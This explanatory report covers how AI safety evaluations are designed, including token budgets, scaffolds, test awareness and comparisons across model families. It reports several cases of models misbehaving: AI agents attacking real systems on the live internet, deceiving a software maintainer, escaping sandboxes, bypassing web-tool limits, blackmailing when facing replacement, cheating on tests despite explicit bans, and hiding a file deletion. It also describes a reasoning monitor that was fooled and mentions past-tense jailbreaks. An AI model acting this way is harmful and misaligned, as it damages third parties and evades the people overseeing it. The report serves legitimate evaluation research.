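Matching the testing effort to the attacker's resources guards against both missed abilities and false alarms. A test with a basic prompt may miss an ability that a well-funded criminal group could bring out. If the concern is an amateur, success after weeks of fine-tuning by specialists would be a false alarm.

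### Reporting the conditions with the score

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) shows how much the conditions of an ability test can matter. It describes attacks by OpenAI models on a simulated company network with stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its runs that finished. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

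The five-hour attack emphasised in news reports was the fastest run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) also gives medians of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes in twelve runs imply a true success rate of at least 78% in this setup, at 95% confidence. How well that result applies to a real company depends on the test conditions, which Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes in detail.

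| Condition of the test | Effect on what the result shows |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off | The result describes the underlying model, not the public product |
| Nobody was monitoring the network and responding | The attack was easier than one on a well-defended company, and the test can't show whether the models would have escaped detection |
| A setup error gave the models access to internal systems at the start | The models showed that they could take over the network from a foothold, not that they could break in from outside |
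| The models had no internet access | The attack was probably harder than it would be for a real attacker |
| The network was small, with no cloud systems or real users | The models had fewer ways in but also less to search through, so the overall effect is unclear |

AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", which is right for the simulated network because more tokens or better tools could only have revealed more ability. But the results may overstate how well the models would do against real companies, because the missing defenders and the setup error both helped them. In the next version, AISI plans to test models starting outside the network separately from models starting with a foothold inside it.

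Reports of GPT-5.6 Sol's failure should also state the test conditions. AISI noted that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or a different prompt, so its score of zero doesn't show that it lacks the ability.

The tests of GPT-6 Astra also show why it is risky to treat a failure as an upper limit on a model's abilities. In September, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". By December, AISI had reported that the same model could take over a hardened network every time. The targets were different and AISI's models had a head start, so the two findings are compatible. But anyone who had concluded from the September result that hardened networks were safe from GPT-6 Astra would have been too confident.

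### When is the curve flat enough?

Suppose an evaluator gives two invented models 100 dangerous tasks at three token limits:

| Limit per task | Tasks solved by model A | Tasks solved by model B |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 tokens | 12 | 12 |
| 5 million tokens | 30 | 30 |
| 50 million tokens | 33 | 48 |

On a graph that gives each tenfold increase in tokens the same width, A's line climbs steeply and then nearly levels off, while B's is straight. A test that stopped at 5 million tokens would have rated the two models as equal.

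Suppose the developer would withhold a model that solved 60 of the tasks, and an attacker could use 500 million tokens per task. If the latest trends continue, A would solve about 36 tasks at that budget and B about 66. The evaluator can reasonably stop testing A, even though its score is still rising slightly. B's result at 50 million tokens is below the threshold, but it doesn't support a claim that B is safe.

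McFadyen and colleagues used a stricter definition of flat, which doesn't depend on any decision. They took the gain from the last doubling of the budget and converted it to a rate per tenfold increase:

remaining growth = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) ÷ log₁₀ 2

A gain of 0.3 points from the last doubling means remaining growth of about 1 point per tenfold increase, since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.301. They described growth below 1 point per tenfold increase as weak.

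This definition is simple to apply, but a few runs can decide whether a curve counts as flat or rising. Five runs on each of 71 hacking tasks make 355 runs, so each success adds 0.28 points. If one run succeeds in the second half of the budget, remaining growth is 0.9 points and the curve counts as flat, but if two runs succeed there, remaining growth is 1.9 points and it counts as rising.

The same sensitivity may explain an apparent disagreement about Mythos Preview. AISI's first report on the model, which Tom's Hardware quoted, found that its performance on simulated networks was still improving at 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues tested a newer version on The Last Ones and classed its performance curve as flat before that point. With five runs of 32 steps each, one more completed step after 50 million tokens would have changed that classification.

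Two other stopping rules use cost. Irregular proposes calculating the cost per success, or the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This usually falls at first as the limit rises, then climbs as runs that won't succeed use more tokens. Stopping at the lowest point gives the most successes for the money, which is useful for estimating what an attack would cost. It isn't a safe stopping point when testing for rare but very harmful abilities, because a determined attacker may be willing to pay more. The cost per success also can't be calculated for a task the model has never solved.

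The METR staff suggest continuing until performance levels off or, if cost matters, until the model has cost more than a person would for the same work. The comparison with human cost makes sense for ordinary jobs but is less reliable for crime, since an attacker may be unable to find an expert willing to help.

For a decision about deployment, a workable rule would combine the shape of the curve with the threshold and the transcripts:

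1. Before testing, write down the largest budget that the attacker could afford and the result that would change the decision.
2. Run every task several times at the highest limit the evaluator can afford, and record when each success occurs. The same runs then show the score at every smaller budget.
3. Stop if the last doubling produced no solution to a task that had never been solved before, and if extending the recent trend to the attacker's budget leaves the result below the threshold.
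4. Before accepting that the curve is flat, read the failed runs. If many of them were still making progress when the tokens ran out, raise the limit.
5. If there isn't enough money to continue, report the score as a lower bound and say how fast it was still rising.

The transcripts matter because a curve can be flat for reasons other than a lack of ability. Without feedback, 34% of runs on Terminal-Bench used the whole budget, compared with 8% or less on the other four benchmarks, where the rest ended because the model kept giving the same answer. More tokens are unlikely to help a model that repeats itself, but a different prompt or scaffold might.

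Evaluators can rarely match a wealthy attacker's budget. According to The Decoder, AISI found that a run of 100 million tokens on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model. The attackers described in the EU's Code of Practice have up to €1 million, enough for more than 10,000 of the Claude runs. Evaluators who claim that such attackers would fail have to extrapolate from tests at smaller budgets, and a trend measured up to 50 million tokens may not hold at budgets thousands of times larger.

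### One deep setup or several shallow ones?

An evaluator with a few weeks can tune one setup thoroughly or try several with little tuning. None of these studies compared the two approaches with equal effort, so the evidence is indirect.

The Naptime result supports tuning one setup thoroughly rather than several lightly. A single well-designed scaffold raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 5% to 71%, and several lightly tuned setups might all have lacked whatever made the difference. Thorough tuning also suits claims about misuse, which depend on the best result an attacker could get.

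The evaluator risks spending those weeks on a setup that doesn't suit the model. A poor choice can greatly lower the score. In tests by Nadgir and colleagues, GPT-5.4 scored 51% in one scaffold and 95% in another. A short trial of several setups on practice tasks reduces this risk. The evaluator can then tune the best one thoroughly and use a different setup only on the tasks the model still fails, since solving a task again adds little evidence of ability.

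Critics object that heavy tuning inflates the score, and the inflation can be large if the evaluator doesn't hold tasks back. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each of 50 tasks, whichever of ten prompts it gets. By chance, the best of the ten prompts will score about 40% on average. An evaluator who reports that figure overstates the model's success rate by ten percentage points.

Taking the final score from held-back tasks removes this error. The error also matters less when testers only want to know whether the model can do something at all. In that case, a genuine success with the tenth prompt is enough to show that it can, unless that prompt gave away part of the solution.

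Overfitting is harder to prevent with simulated networks, because each one is a single large task and there may be no similar network to hold back for testing. An evaluator who kept adjusting the scaffold after failed runs could end up building the network's layout into the scaffold. Overfitting doesn't explain the Zero Energy result, since the models solved that network the first time AISI used it.

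A real attacker has no reason to avoid overfitting. Someone who wants to break into one company can adjust the prompts and tools to that company's network after every failure, as long as the defenders don't notice. A score on held-back tasks may therefore underestimate what a persistent attacker could do to a single target.

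## Varying the conditions in tests of behaviour

An evaluator who wants to know what a persistent attacker could achieve looks for the setup in which the model does best. Tests of behaviour have no best setup, so the evaluator has to search across the conditions in which people will use the system, and a failure may appear in only a few of them. For example, a model may be honest through a hundred easy jobs and lie in the one that is going badly. If every test job is easy, a better prompt or a larger budget will not reveal this.

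According to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*, Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were easier to misuse when they operated a computer through its graphical interface. In that setting they sometimes knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons. Anthropic had only recently developed the tests that showed this, and an evaluator who tested the models only in chat could have missed it. AISI found in 2026 that even the phrasing of a user's message affects how sycophantic a model is, meaning how readily it tells people what they want to hear.

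Suppose a model misbehaves in only one of 20 kinds of job, and in half of its runs on that kind. An evaluator with 100 runs who picks five kinds at random and runs each 20 times has only a one in four chance of including the bad one. Running all 20 kinds five times each would reveal the failure about 97% of the time. Repeats are often worthwhile in a test of ability, but here it is better to use the runs to cover more kinds of job.

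This assumes that the evaluator has thought of all 20 kinds. Researchers now partly automate the search with tools such as Petri, in which one model sets up scenarios for another. Anthropic explored many simulated workplaces in this way and found agents that altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript or coached a human stand-in. It had earlier found models blackmailing people in staged scenarios, and has since reported substantial progress on those. A good result in a familiar scenario is therefore weak evidence about unfamiliar ones.

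### The same safety questions in four configurations

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested whether safety scores hold up when the scaffold changes. Six models from six developers answered four sets of questions:

- **BBQ** has 800 questions that test for social stereotypes. In some, the passage doesn't contain the answer, and the right choice is to say so.
- **TruthfulQA** has 817 questions about common misconceptions.
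- **XSTest and OR-Bench** supplied 500 requests. A model should refuse 125 of them and help with the other 375, which only sound dangerous.
- **The sycophancy set** has 500 opinion questions from users who have already revealed their own views.

Each model answered each question in four configurations. In the first, it received the question directly. In the second, it worked in a ReAct loop with a calculator, a scratchpad and a tool for searching the prompt. In the third, a second copy of the model criticised the first copy's answer, and the first copy could then revise it. In the fourth, called map-reduce, the model split the question into parts, answered each separately and combined the results. After exclusions, Gringras had 60,112 scored answers.

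The average share of safe answers was 75.9% with direct questions, 75.1% in the ReAct loop and 75.0% with the critic. The ReAct and critic results were both within 2 points of the result with direct questions, a difference Gringras had registered in advance as too small to matter. Map-reduce scored 68.6%, 7.3 points lower than with direct questions, which is about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

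The small ReAct effect offers little reassurance about agents that browse the web or run code for hours. The loop called the model again only if the model used a tool, which happened in about a quarter of the runs with records. In the rest, the agent setup produced only a single answer to a slightly different prompt.

The critic's average effect was small, but its effects on some tests were larger. It raised scores by 4.1 points on TruthfulQA and 2.1 on sycophancy, but lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on the BBQ questions where the passage contained the answer.

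Map-reduce also affected the models very differently:

| Model | Change in overall score in map-reduce (points) | Non-sycophantic answers, direct | Non-sycophantic answers, map-reduce | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −15.5 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −15.1 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | −6.9 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| Mistral Large 2 | −6.1 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
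| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.9 | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +0.8 | – | – | – |

On the same sycophancy questions, Opus's score fell by 16.8 points and Llama's rose by 18.8. With about 500 questions per model, changes this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. The average across the five models moved by only 0.4 points, which is another case where the average doesn't show the interactions. Gemini has no sycophancy result because an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had answered those questions, so Gringras had to discard 2,000 records.

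Gringras built the testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, and asks for an independent replication. Leaving Opus 4.6 out of the analysis reduces the map-reduce drop from 7.3 to 5.6 points, so the main finding doesn't depend on that model.

### How the answer options went missing

Most of the map-reduce drop came from TruthfulQA, where the score fell from 83.5% to 64.2%, and from BBQ. Both use multiple-choice questions. Take a question about whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, with several possible answers. In map-reduce, it goes through three steps:

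1. The first call to the model receives the question and its options and breaks the problem into sub-questions, such as "What happens to a joint when it cracks?"
2. Separate calls, which Gringras refers to as workers, each answer one sub-question. They don't see the original question.
3. A last call receives the original question, the options and the workers' answers, and picks an option.

The first call rarely copied the answer options into the sub-questions. Gringras traced 150 map-reduce runs on three of the models and found signs of answer options in 75 of the 150 inputs to the first call, but in only 8 of the 423 inputs to workers. The workers were therefore answering an open question, often with no indication of which distinctions mattered. The last call had the information needed to correct their errors but often failed to do so. About 92% of the errors in map-reduce were confident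 wrong answers, rather than refusals or unreadable replies.

To check this explanation, Gringras put the options back into every worker's prompt, with a note to consider them, and reran 200 questions on five models. Opus gave 189 safe answers when asked directly, 157 in ordinary map-reduce, and 186 with the options restored. GPT-5.2 recovered only 12 of the 30 safe answers it had lost, and Llama recovered none of its 15. The missing options seem to explain nearly all of the drop for Opus and little or none of it for Llama. The added note may also have helped, so the recovery may not be due to the options alone.

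A small comparison suggests that losing information matters more than dividing the work. On 50 BBQ questions, DeepSeek's score fell 28 points in Gringras's version of map-reduce, but only 4 in a version built with LangChain, a popular software library, where every worker also saw the original question.

Sycophancy seems to involve a different kind of information. When Opus split up these questions, about half of its sets of sub-questions mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions. It gave a non-sycophantic answer 19% of the time in those cases and 46% in the others. Llama passed on such details for only a quarter of the questions, so most of its workers may have lacked the information needed to flatter the user. Gringras found this pattern after the fact, and the questions where politics came up may have invited flattery anyway.

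Whether the 7.3-point drop counts as a safety failure depends on which product the claim is about. If a product splits up questions in this way, its customers will get the worse answers, whatever the cause. For a product that doesn't, the drop shows only that a badly designed scaffold can lose part of the question. Gringras wants regulators to require a test with at least one such scaffold for every model meant for agents. That seems too broad, because it would cost money to test for a fault that many products don't have. Gringras also proposes checking what information reaches each call to the model, which is cheaper and more useful.

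### Changes in the answers and changes in the scoring

Gringras also asked five models 220 questions, once with answer options and once without. A program scored the multiple-choice answers by finding the chosen letter, and another model judged the open-ended ones.

| Questions | Score with options | Score without options | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
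| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

On the three sets of safety questions, the models scored about 5 to 20 points better without answer options. They scored worse on general knowledge, perhaps because recognising a right answer is easier than producing one. A sycophantic model may find the flattering answer easier to choose when it is listed as an option. But the question format and scoring method changed together, so the figures can't show how much of each difference comes from the model's behaviour.

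The format may also change which model looks safest. On the 70 sycophancy questions in this part of the study, GPT-5.2 came first when the questions had multiple-choice options (57% against 42% for Opus), and Opus came first when they did not (75% against 60%). Gringras presents this as a change in the ranking, but Opus was already ahead on the main study's full set of 500 multiple-choice questions, by 49.0% to 42.5%. The apparent reversal may therefore come partly from which 70 questions were sampled.

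A scoring rule alone can produce a finding. An earlier version of the study detected refusals by searching for keywords, which can misclassify a refusal as partial compliance if the agent discusses the request at length first. When Gringras scored the same answers with a model as judge instead, four of five exploratory findings turned out to be false, reversed or overstated.

| What changed | Effect on the result | Did the system's answers change? |
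|---|---|---|
| Map-reduce replaced direct questions on TruthfulQA | Score fell by 19.3 points | Yes, largely because workers saw a different question |
| Open-ended questions replaced multiple choice on sycophancy | Score rose by 19.6 points | Yes, but the scoring changed too |
| A judge replaced the keyword rule for DeepSeek's borderline requests | An apparent 14.2-point drop became a 3.6-point rise | No |
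| Unreadable multiple-choice answers from Opus in map-reduce counted as unsafe instead of being left out | The drop grew from 10.7 to 14.7 points | No |

The judge agreed with a second judge, Opus 4.6, on about 95% of the answers that both scored, but two models can make the same mistakes. Gringras also read the answers next to their scores and found that a fault in the answer-reading software had created a false gap of 48 points.

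A correct score can still mislead if it combines different failures. In the map-reduce configuration, the average score on XSTest and OR-Bench rose by 8.4 points, mostly because models refused fewer harmless requests. But Llama's refusal rate on dangerous requests also fell, from 94.4% to 83.2%. Because three quarters of the requests are harmless, a model's safety score can rise even when it helps with more of the requests it should refuse.

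All four sets test fairly mild failures. Gringras didn't test deception, sabotage or dangerous knowledge, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to the failures that worry evaluators most.

### Instructions that change the failure

A product's standing instructions can change behaviour even when the model and the structure of the scaffold stay the same. Gringras tested this with three chains that made the same four calls but gave the model increasingly forceful instructions to check for bias or misconceptions. The mildest version changed BBQ scores by less than 4 points. The most forceful lowered them for all six models, by between 2.3 points (Opus) and 22.0 points (Mistral). But the forceful instructions about misconceptions raised every model's TruthfulQA score, by up to 18.7 points for Llama.

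When the models checked for bias, their share of "unknown" replies rose from 9.4% to 31.6% on the BBQ questions where the passage gave the answer. Much of the lost accuracy therefore came from excessive caution. Because these replies were marked wrong just as stereotyped answers were, the drop in accuracy does not show that checking for bias made the models more biased.

A developer that tests a model only with its own product's instructions learns little about how the model will behave in another company's agent. Testing only without those instructions may lead the developer to report a failure that its own customers would rarely see.

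The instructions also have to reach the part of the system that does the work. In Gringras's traces, words from the standing instructions reached every worker, though the answer options rarely did. That doesn't show that the workers followed the instructions. An evaluator testing an agent that delegates jobs would need to check both that the instructions reach the workers and that the workers follow them.

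### A weakness that similar tests share

Varying the test conditions helps only if they differ in a way that can expose the failure. If a model behaves better when it recognises that it is being tested, ten different test scenes can all miss the same failure. Similarly, tests on rats and dogs both missed skin allergies because nobody tested for them.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of real jobs but in 1% of the jobs it recognises as tests. If it recognises 90% of tests and treats the rest as real jobs, it will misbehave in 2.9% of test runs. Adding more test scenarios that are equally easy to recognise will make the measured rate more precise, but the rate will stay far below 20%.

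Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned about whether it was in a test and then generally behaved more safely, according to Upstox, an Indian broker's news service. Anthropic described the effect as moderate. It thought it could still learn about important problems because it had improved its tests and had other evidence from tools for examining the model's internal workings and from behaviour in pilot deployments. Adding these kinds of evidence is more useful than adding more staged tests, because a model that recognises a staged scene may not think a pilot deployment is staged.

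Some clues that a model is being tested come from the testing platform, so changing the scenario doesn't remove them. In April 2026 AISI described an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox (an isolated test environment). Despite AISI's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. Any model that can do this will have the same clue in every test on that platform.

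Test awareness can also make behaviour worse. A model that thinks nothing around it is real may do things it would otherwise avoid. If that belief were sincere and correct, the bad behaviour would be a false alarm. Anthropic had to consider this possibility after several of its models attacked real systems.

### What happened on the live internet

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents that occurred across seven runs of its hacking tests. Each prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. The prompts didn't specify which systems the model was allowed to attack. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package to the main public repository of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

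Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic had accepted this as its likely belief, but later withdrew that conclusion as too strong. Its researchers reran the models from points in the middle of the original transcripts, in some cases after editing the evidence:

| Model | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Made it clearer that the network was real | It acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous |
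| Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a company it knew was real | Added clues that nobody had authorised the attack | It went ahead significantly less often |
| An internal research model, which had stopped once it realised that its target was real | Reran it from earlier points | It kept attacking in most of the reruns |

Changing one piece of evidence in a transcript is a much more precise way to vary the conditions than writing new scenes. The rest of the transcript stays the same, so the evaluator can see whether that evidence affects the model's behaviour. The method also shows the danger of relying on a single run, since the research model's good behaviour may have been luck.

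A model may therefore treat a real network as simulated, and any harm it causes there will be real. When Anthropic rebuilt the situation as a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, and only after stating that the environment was simulated. Because they were right, the 30% might be a false alarm, but it might also be an early sign of the same habit of explaining away the evidence. Anthropic was cautious about applying the figure to the real world.

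Anthropic's tests before release hadn't revealed failures this serious. None had combined mixed signals about what was real with a hacking task that had no intended solution within its limits. Anthropic has since added such a test, which should catch a repeat of these failures but can't cover other combinations that nobody has thought of.

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, and its *Incident Report* (2026) describes how some of them acted against real people. The institute ran seven models on two simulated networks, 122 times in all, with the developers' hacking filters off. In 10 runs, agents took 19 actions outside the task. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to persuade its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

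Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that, of the 10 runs in which a model took such action, nine were among Mythos 5's 43 runs and one was among GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. The other five models took no such action in 44 runs, but that is only about nine runs each. Nine runs without the action are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to 28%.

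The runs also weren't independent. One agent left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub offering to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Each run starts afresh in a sealed environment, but on the live internet one run can change the conditions of the next. Nine bad runs in 43 may therefore overstate how often the behaviour would begin on its own.

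An error in the prompt partly explains the misbehaviour. In a number of runs, it led the agent to think that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. But the agent also misbehaved in some runs with the correct instructions. AISI also hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it assumed that models with safety training wouldn't need that instruction. Running the same task with and without it would show how much it matters.

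As in Anthropic's cases, it is unclear what the model thought it was doing. AISI couldn't yet say for certain when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed the scenario was fictional.

No customer could buy the configurations that AISI tested, so the incident doesn't show that the products are unsafe as sold. The filters on Anthropic's public Fable 5 model would have blocked all three of the company's own incidents that it studied in depth. But milder problems have appeared outside hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases from evaluations and from staff use of Claude. The model submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, got data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening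 services to get around limits in its web tool. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

A simulation might easily have missed these cases, because an evaluator who builds a copy of a website has to decide in advance to include the fee, the flaw or the sensitive form. The live web contains obstacles that nobody planned, and the failures were the ways Claude got around them.

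### Realism without the damage

After the October report, Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). AISI no longer allows internet access by default in hacking tests and now requires a justification for it. Both decisions are reasonable, because the people who maintain websites and public software never agreed to be part of a test. But the restrictions also make it more likely that the next failure of this kind will first appear in ordinary use.

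Blocking dangerous actions just before they run keeps some of a test's realism. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The evaluator can still count the attempt as a failure, but can't see what the model would have done next. The classifier can also only block what it recognises. Anthropic tried another kind of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, on the Mythos 5 incident. That monitor accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated, too.

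Evaluators can also recreate a live system's failure in a simulation and use it to test other models. In September 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. This was a useful warning that put no real software at risk. But a low rate in the same simulation would be harder to trust, since a model might behave well only because it recognised the simulation.

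Restarting from the middle of a real transcript may reduce that problem, because the evidence the model sees is authentic up to that point. The evaluator can record the model's next action without letting it reach the internet. This works only for situations that have already occurred and been recorded, so it depends on developers and outside testers sharing their transcripts. Anthropic has published the transcript from the Mythos 5 incident.

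## Testing across model families

Running one test on several developers' models can help show where a failure comes from. If only one model fails, the cause probably lies in that model or in a poor fit between the model and the test. If models from every developer fail, the cause may be something common to how companies now build them, or the test may make almost any model fail. Evaluators can also use models from other families as attackers or graders, but this helps only if those models have different blind spots.

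### A failure that every developer's models showed

Anthropic ran an early test of this kind in 2025. According to the study highlights reproduced in beSpacific's *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic placed 16 models from several developers in invented companies, gave each one a harmless business goal, and let it send emails on its own and read sensitive information. The company then either planned to replace the model or changed direction in a way that conflicted with the model's goal. Models from every developer acted against the company in at least some cases when they had no other way to avoid replacement or reach their goal. VentureBeat reported that leading models resorted to blackmail at rates between 65% and 96% when they faced both replacement and a conflict with their goal.

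The failure was therefore not peculiar to Claude. It is harder to say how much of it came from the scenario. According to Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, the researchers deliberately left the models no harmless way to succeed, and models generally preferred ethical means when they had any. Leaving only a harmful option will raise the blackmail rate in any model that pursues its goal persistently. Rerunning the scenario with an acceptable option would distinguish the models, because any that still chose blackmail would have a problem that the others didn't.

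When Anthropic published the study, it knew of no such behaviour in real use. By summer 2026, it could cite a milder case. A volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a Python charting library, rejected code from an autonomous OpenClaw agent, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. No researcher had staged this, and the agent could have moved on to another project, so forced choices can't explain every failure of this type.

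Hacking tests are a clearer example of a test that contributes to the failure. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 hacking tasks. With an ordinary prompt, all but one cheated, for example by searching the web for published solutions or reading the flag from files on the testing infrastructure. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating, and cheating inflated some models' scores as much as fivefold. When 21 of 22 models use loopholes, the evaluator should fix the test before drawing conclusions about any of them. An evaluator who had tested only the one model that didn't cheat would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

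Kouremetis then told the models not to cheat, and in the strictest version listed the forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The overall cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more than before. Those four increases may be due to chance, since each model ran each task only once per prompt. The continued cheating by the eight is stronger evidence, because a model that ignores an explicit ban can't have misunderstood what the task allowed. The stricter prompt showed a difference between models that wasn't visible with the ordinary prompt.

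| Result across families | Possible explanations | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| One model fails and the rest pass | A flaw in that model, or a test that suits it badly | Read its transcripts, then try it in another scaffold |
| Nearly every model fails | A tendency common to current models, or a test with loopholes or no acceptable way to succeed | Repair the test and rerun all the models |
| No model fails | The failure is absent or rare, or the test can't reveal it | Add a model that is known to have the failure |

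### Differences within a family

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of models on 17 benchmarks. One benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary jobs, which researchers call reward hacking. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that this benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

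The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios. These are nine of the 20 models:

| Developer | Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
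| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Two Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash, differ by about 55 percentage points, while the best and worst of all 20 models differ by 62. Gemini 3.8 Flash is from an earlier generation than Neon and belongs to Google's line of faster, cheaper models, so the difference could come from size, age or training. An evaluator who used Neon's result to estimate Flash's would have been wrong by a factor of nearly eight.

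Even within the Gemini 4 generation, the rates ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%, while the two GPT-6.2 models had almost identical rates. Closely related models can behave alike, but an evaluator can find that out only by testing each one.

A model's developer is some indication of how often it will cheat, since OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models that cheated least. But a developer's standing can change within months. In July 2026 AISI published results from its own hacking tests, in which OpenAI's models tried to cheat more often than Anthropic's. According to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study, GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, compared with 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. The gap between the highest and lowest rates is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap between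 GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 could be.

In the same month, OpenAI agents working on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym escaped their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A ranking of the two developers based on the evidence from July would have been wrong in December. Both the models and the tests had changed, so the reversal doesn't show how much OpenAI's training had improved.

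The ranking also depends on which failure is tested. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the most resistant to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. A buyer who chose an agent by its cheating score would learn nothing about its resistance to these attacks.

The averages can also hide differences between scenarios. A model that always cheats in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others scores 4%, and so does a model that cheats once in every 25 runs of each scenario. The two 4.1% scores in the table could therefore reflect quite different problems, so the results for each environment, which Gray Swan publishes, are worth checking. The estimates are also imprecise, with a confidence interval for Opus 5.5 that runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations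 to AI developers.

Cross-family studies often test only one or a few models from each family, and a single model represents its family poorly. Anthropic's 2026 follow-up to *Agentic Misalignment* tested 14 models from six developers. Six were Anthropic's own, and xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot had one each. This sample is large enough to show that a behaviour occurs outside Claude, but too small to show how DeepSeek's models in general compare with Moonshot's.

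### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. OpenAI (2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four of its own models. Two of these, o3 and o4-mini, reason at length before they answer, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 don't.

In Anthropic's simulations, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to cooperate with misuse, and sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that every model except o3 was sycophantic to some degree.

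OpenAI treated most of this as confirmation. It had already seen that its reasoning models were more robust, and the weaknesses broadly matched problems it was working on. It valued Anthropic's less conventional tests, such as those on whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior", because they went beyond the areas it prioritised.

In OpenAI's tests, Anthropic's Claude models were most vulnerable to "past tense" attacks, which turn a harmful request into a question about history. The models refused to give tactics for promoting racism, but answered when asked which tactics had worked in the past. They also declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in tests of factual accuracy, which OpenAI ran without web search. In staged scenarios that tempted models to lie or sabotage work, Opus 4 did worse with reasoning on than with it off. An evaluator who assumed that reasoning makes a model safer, and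 tested only with it on, would have got a misleading result.

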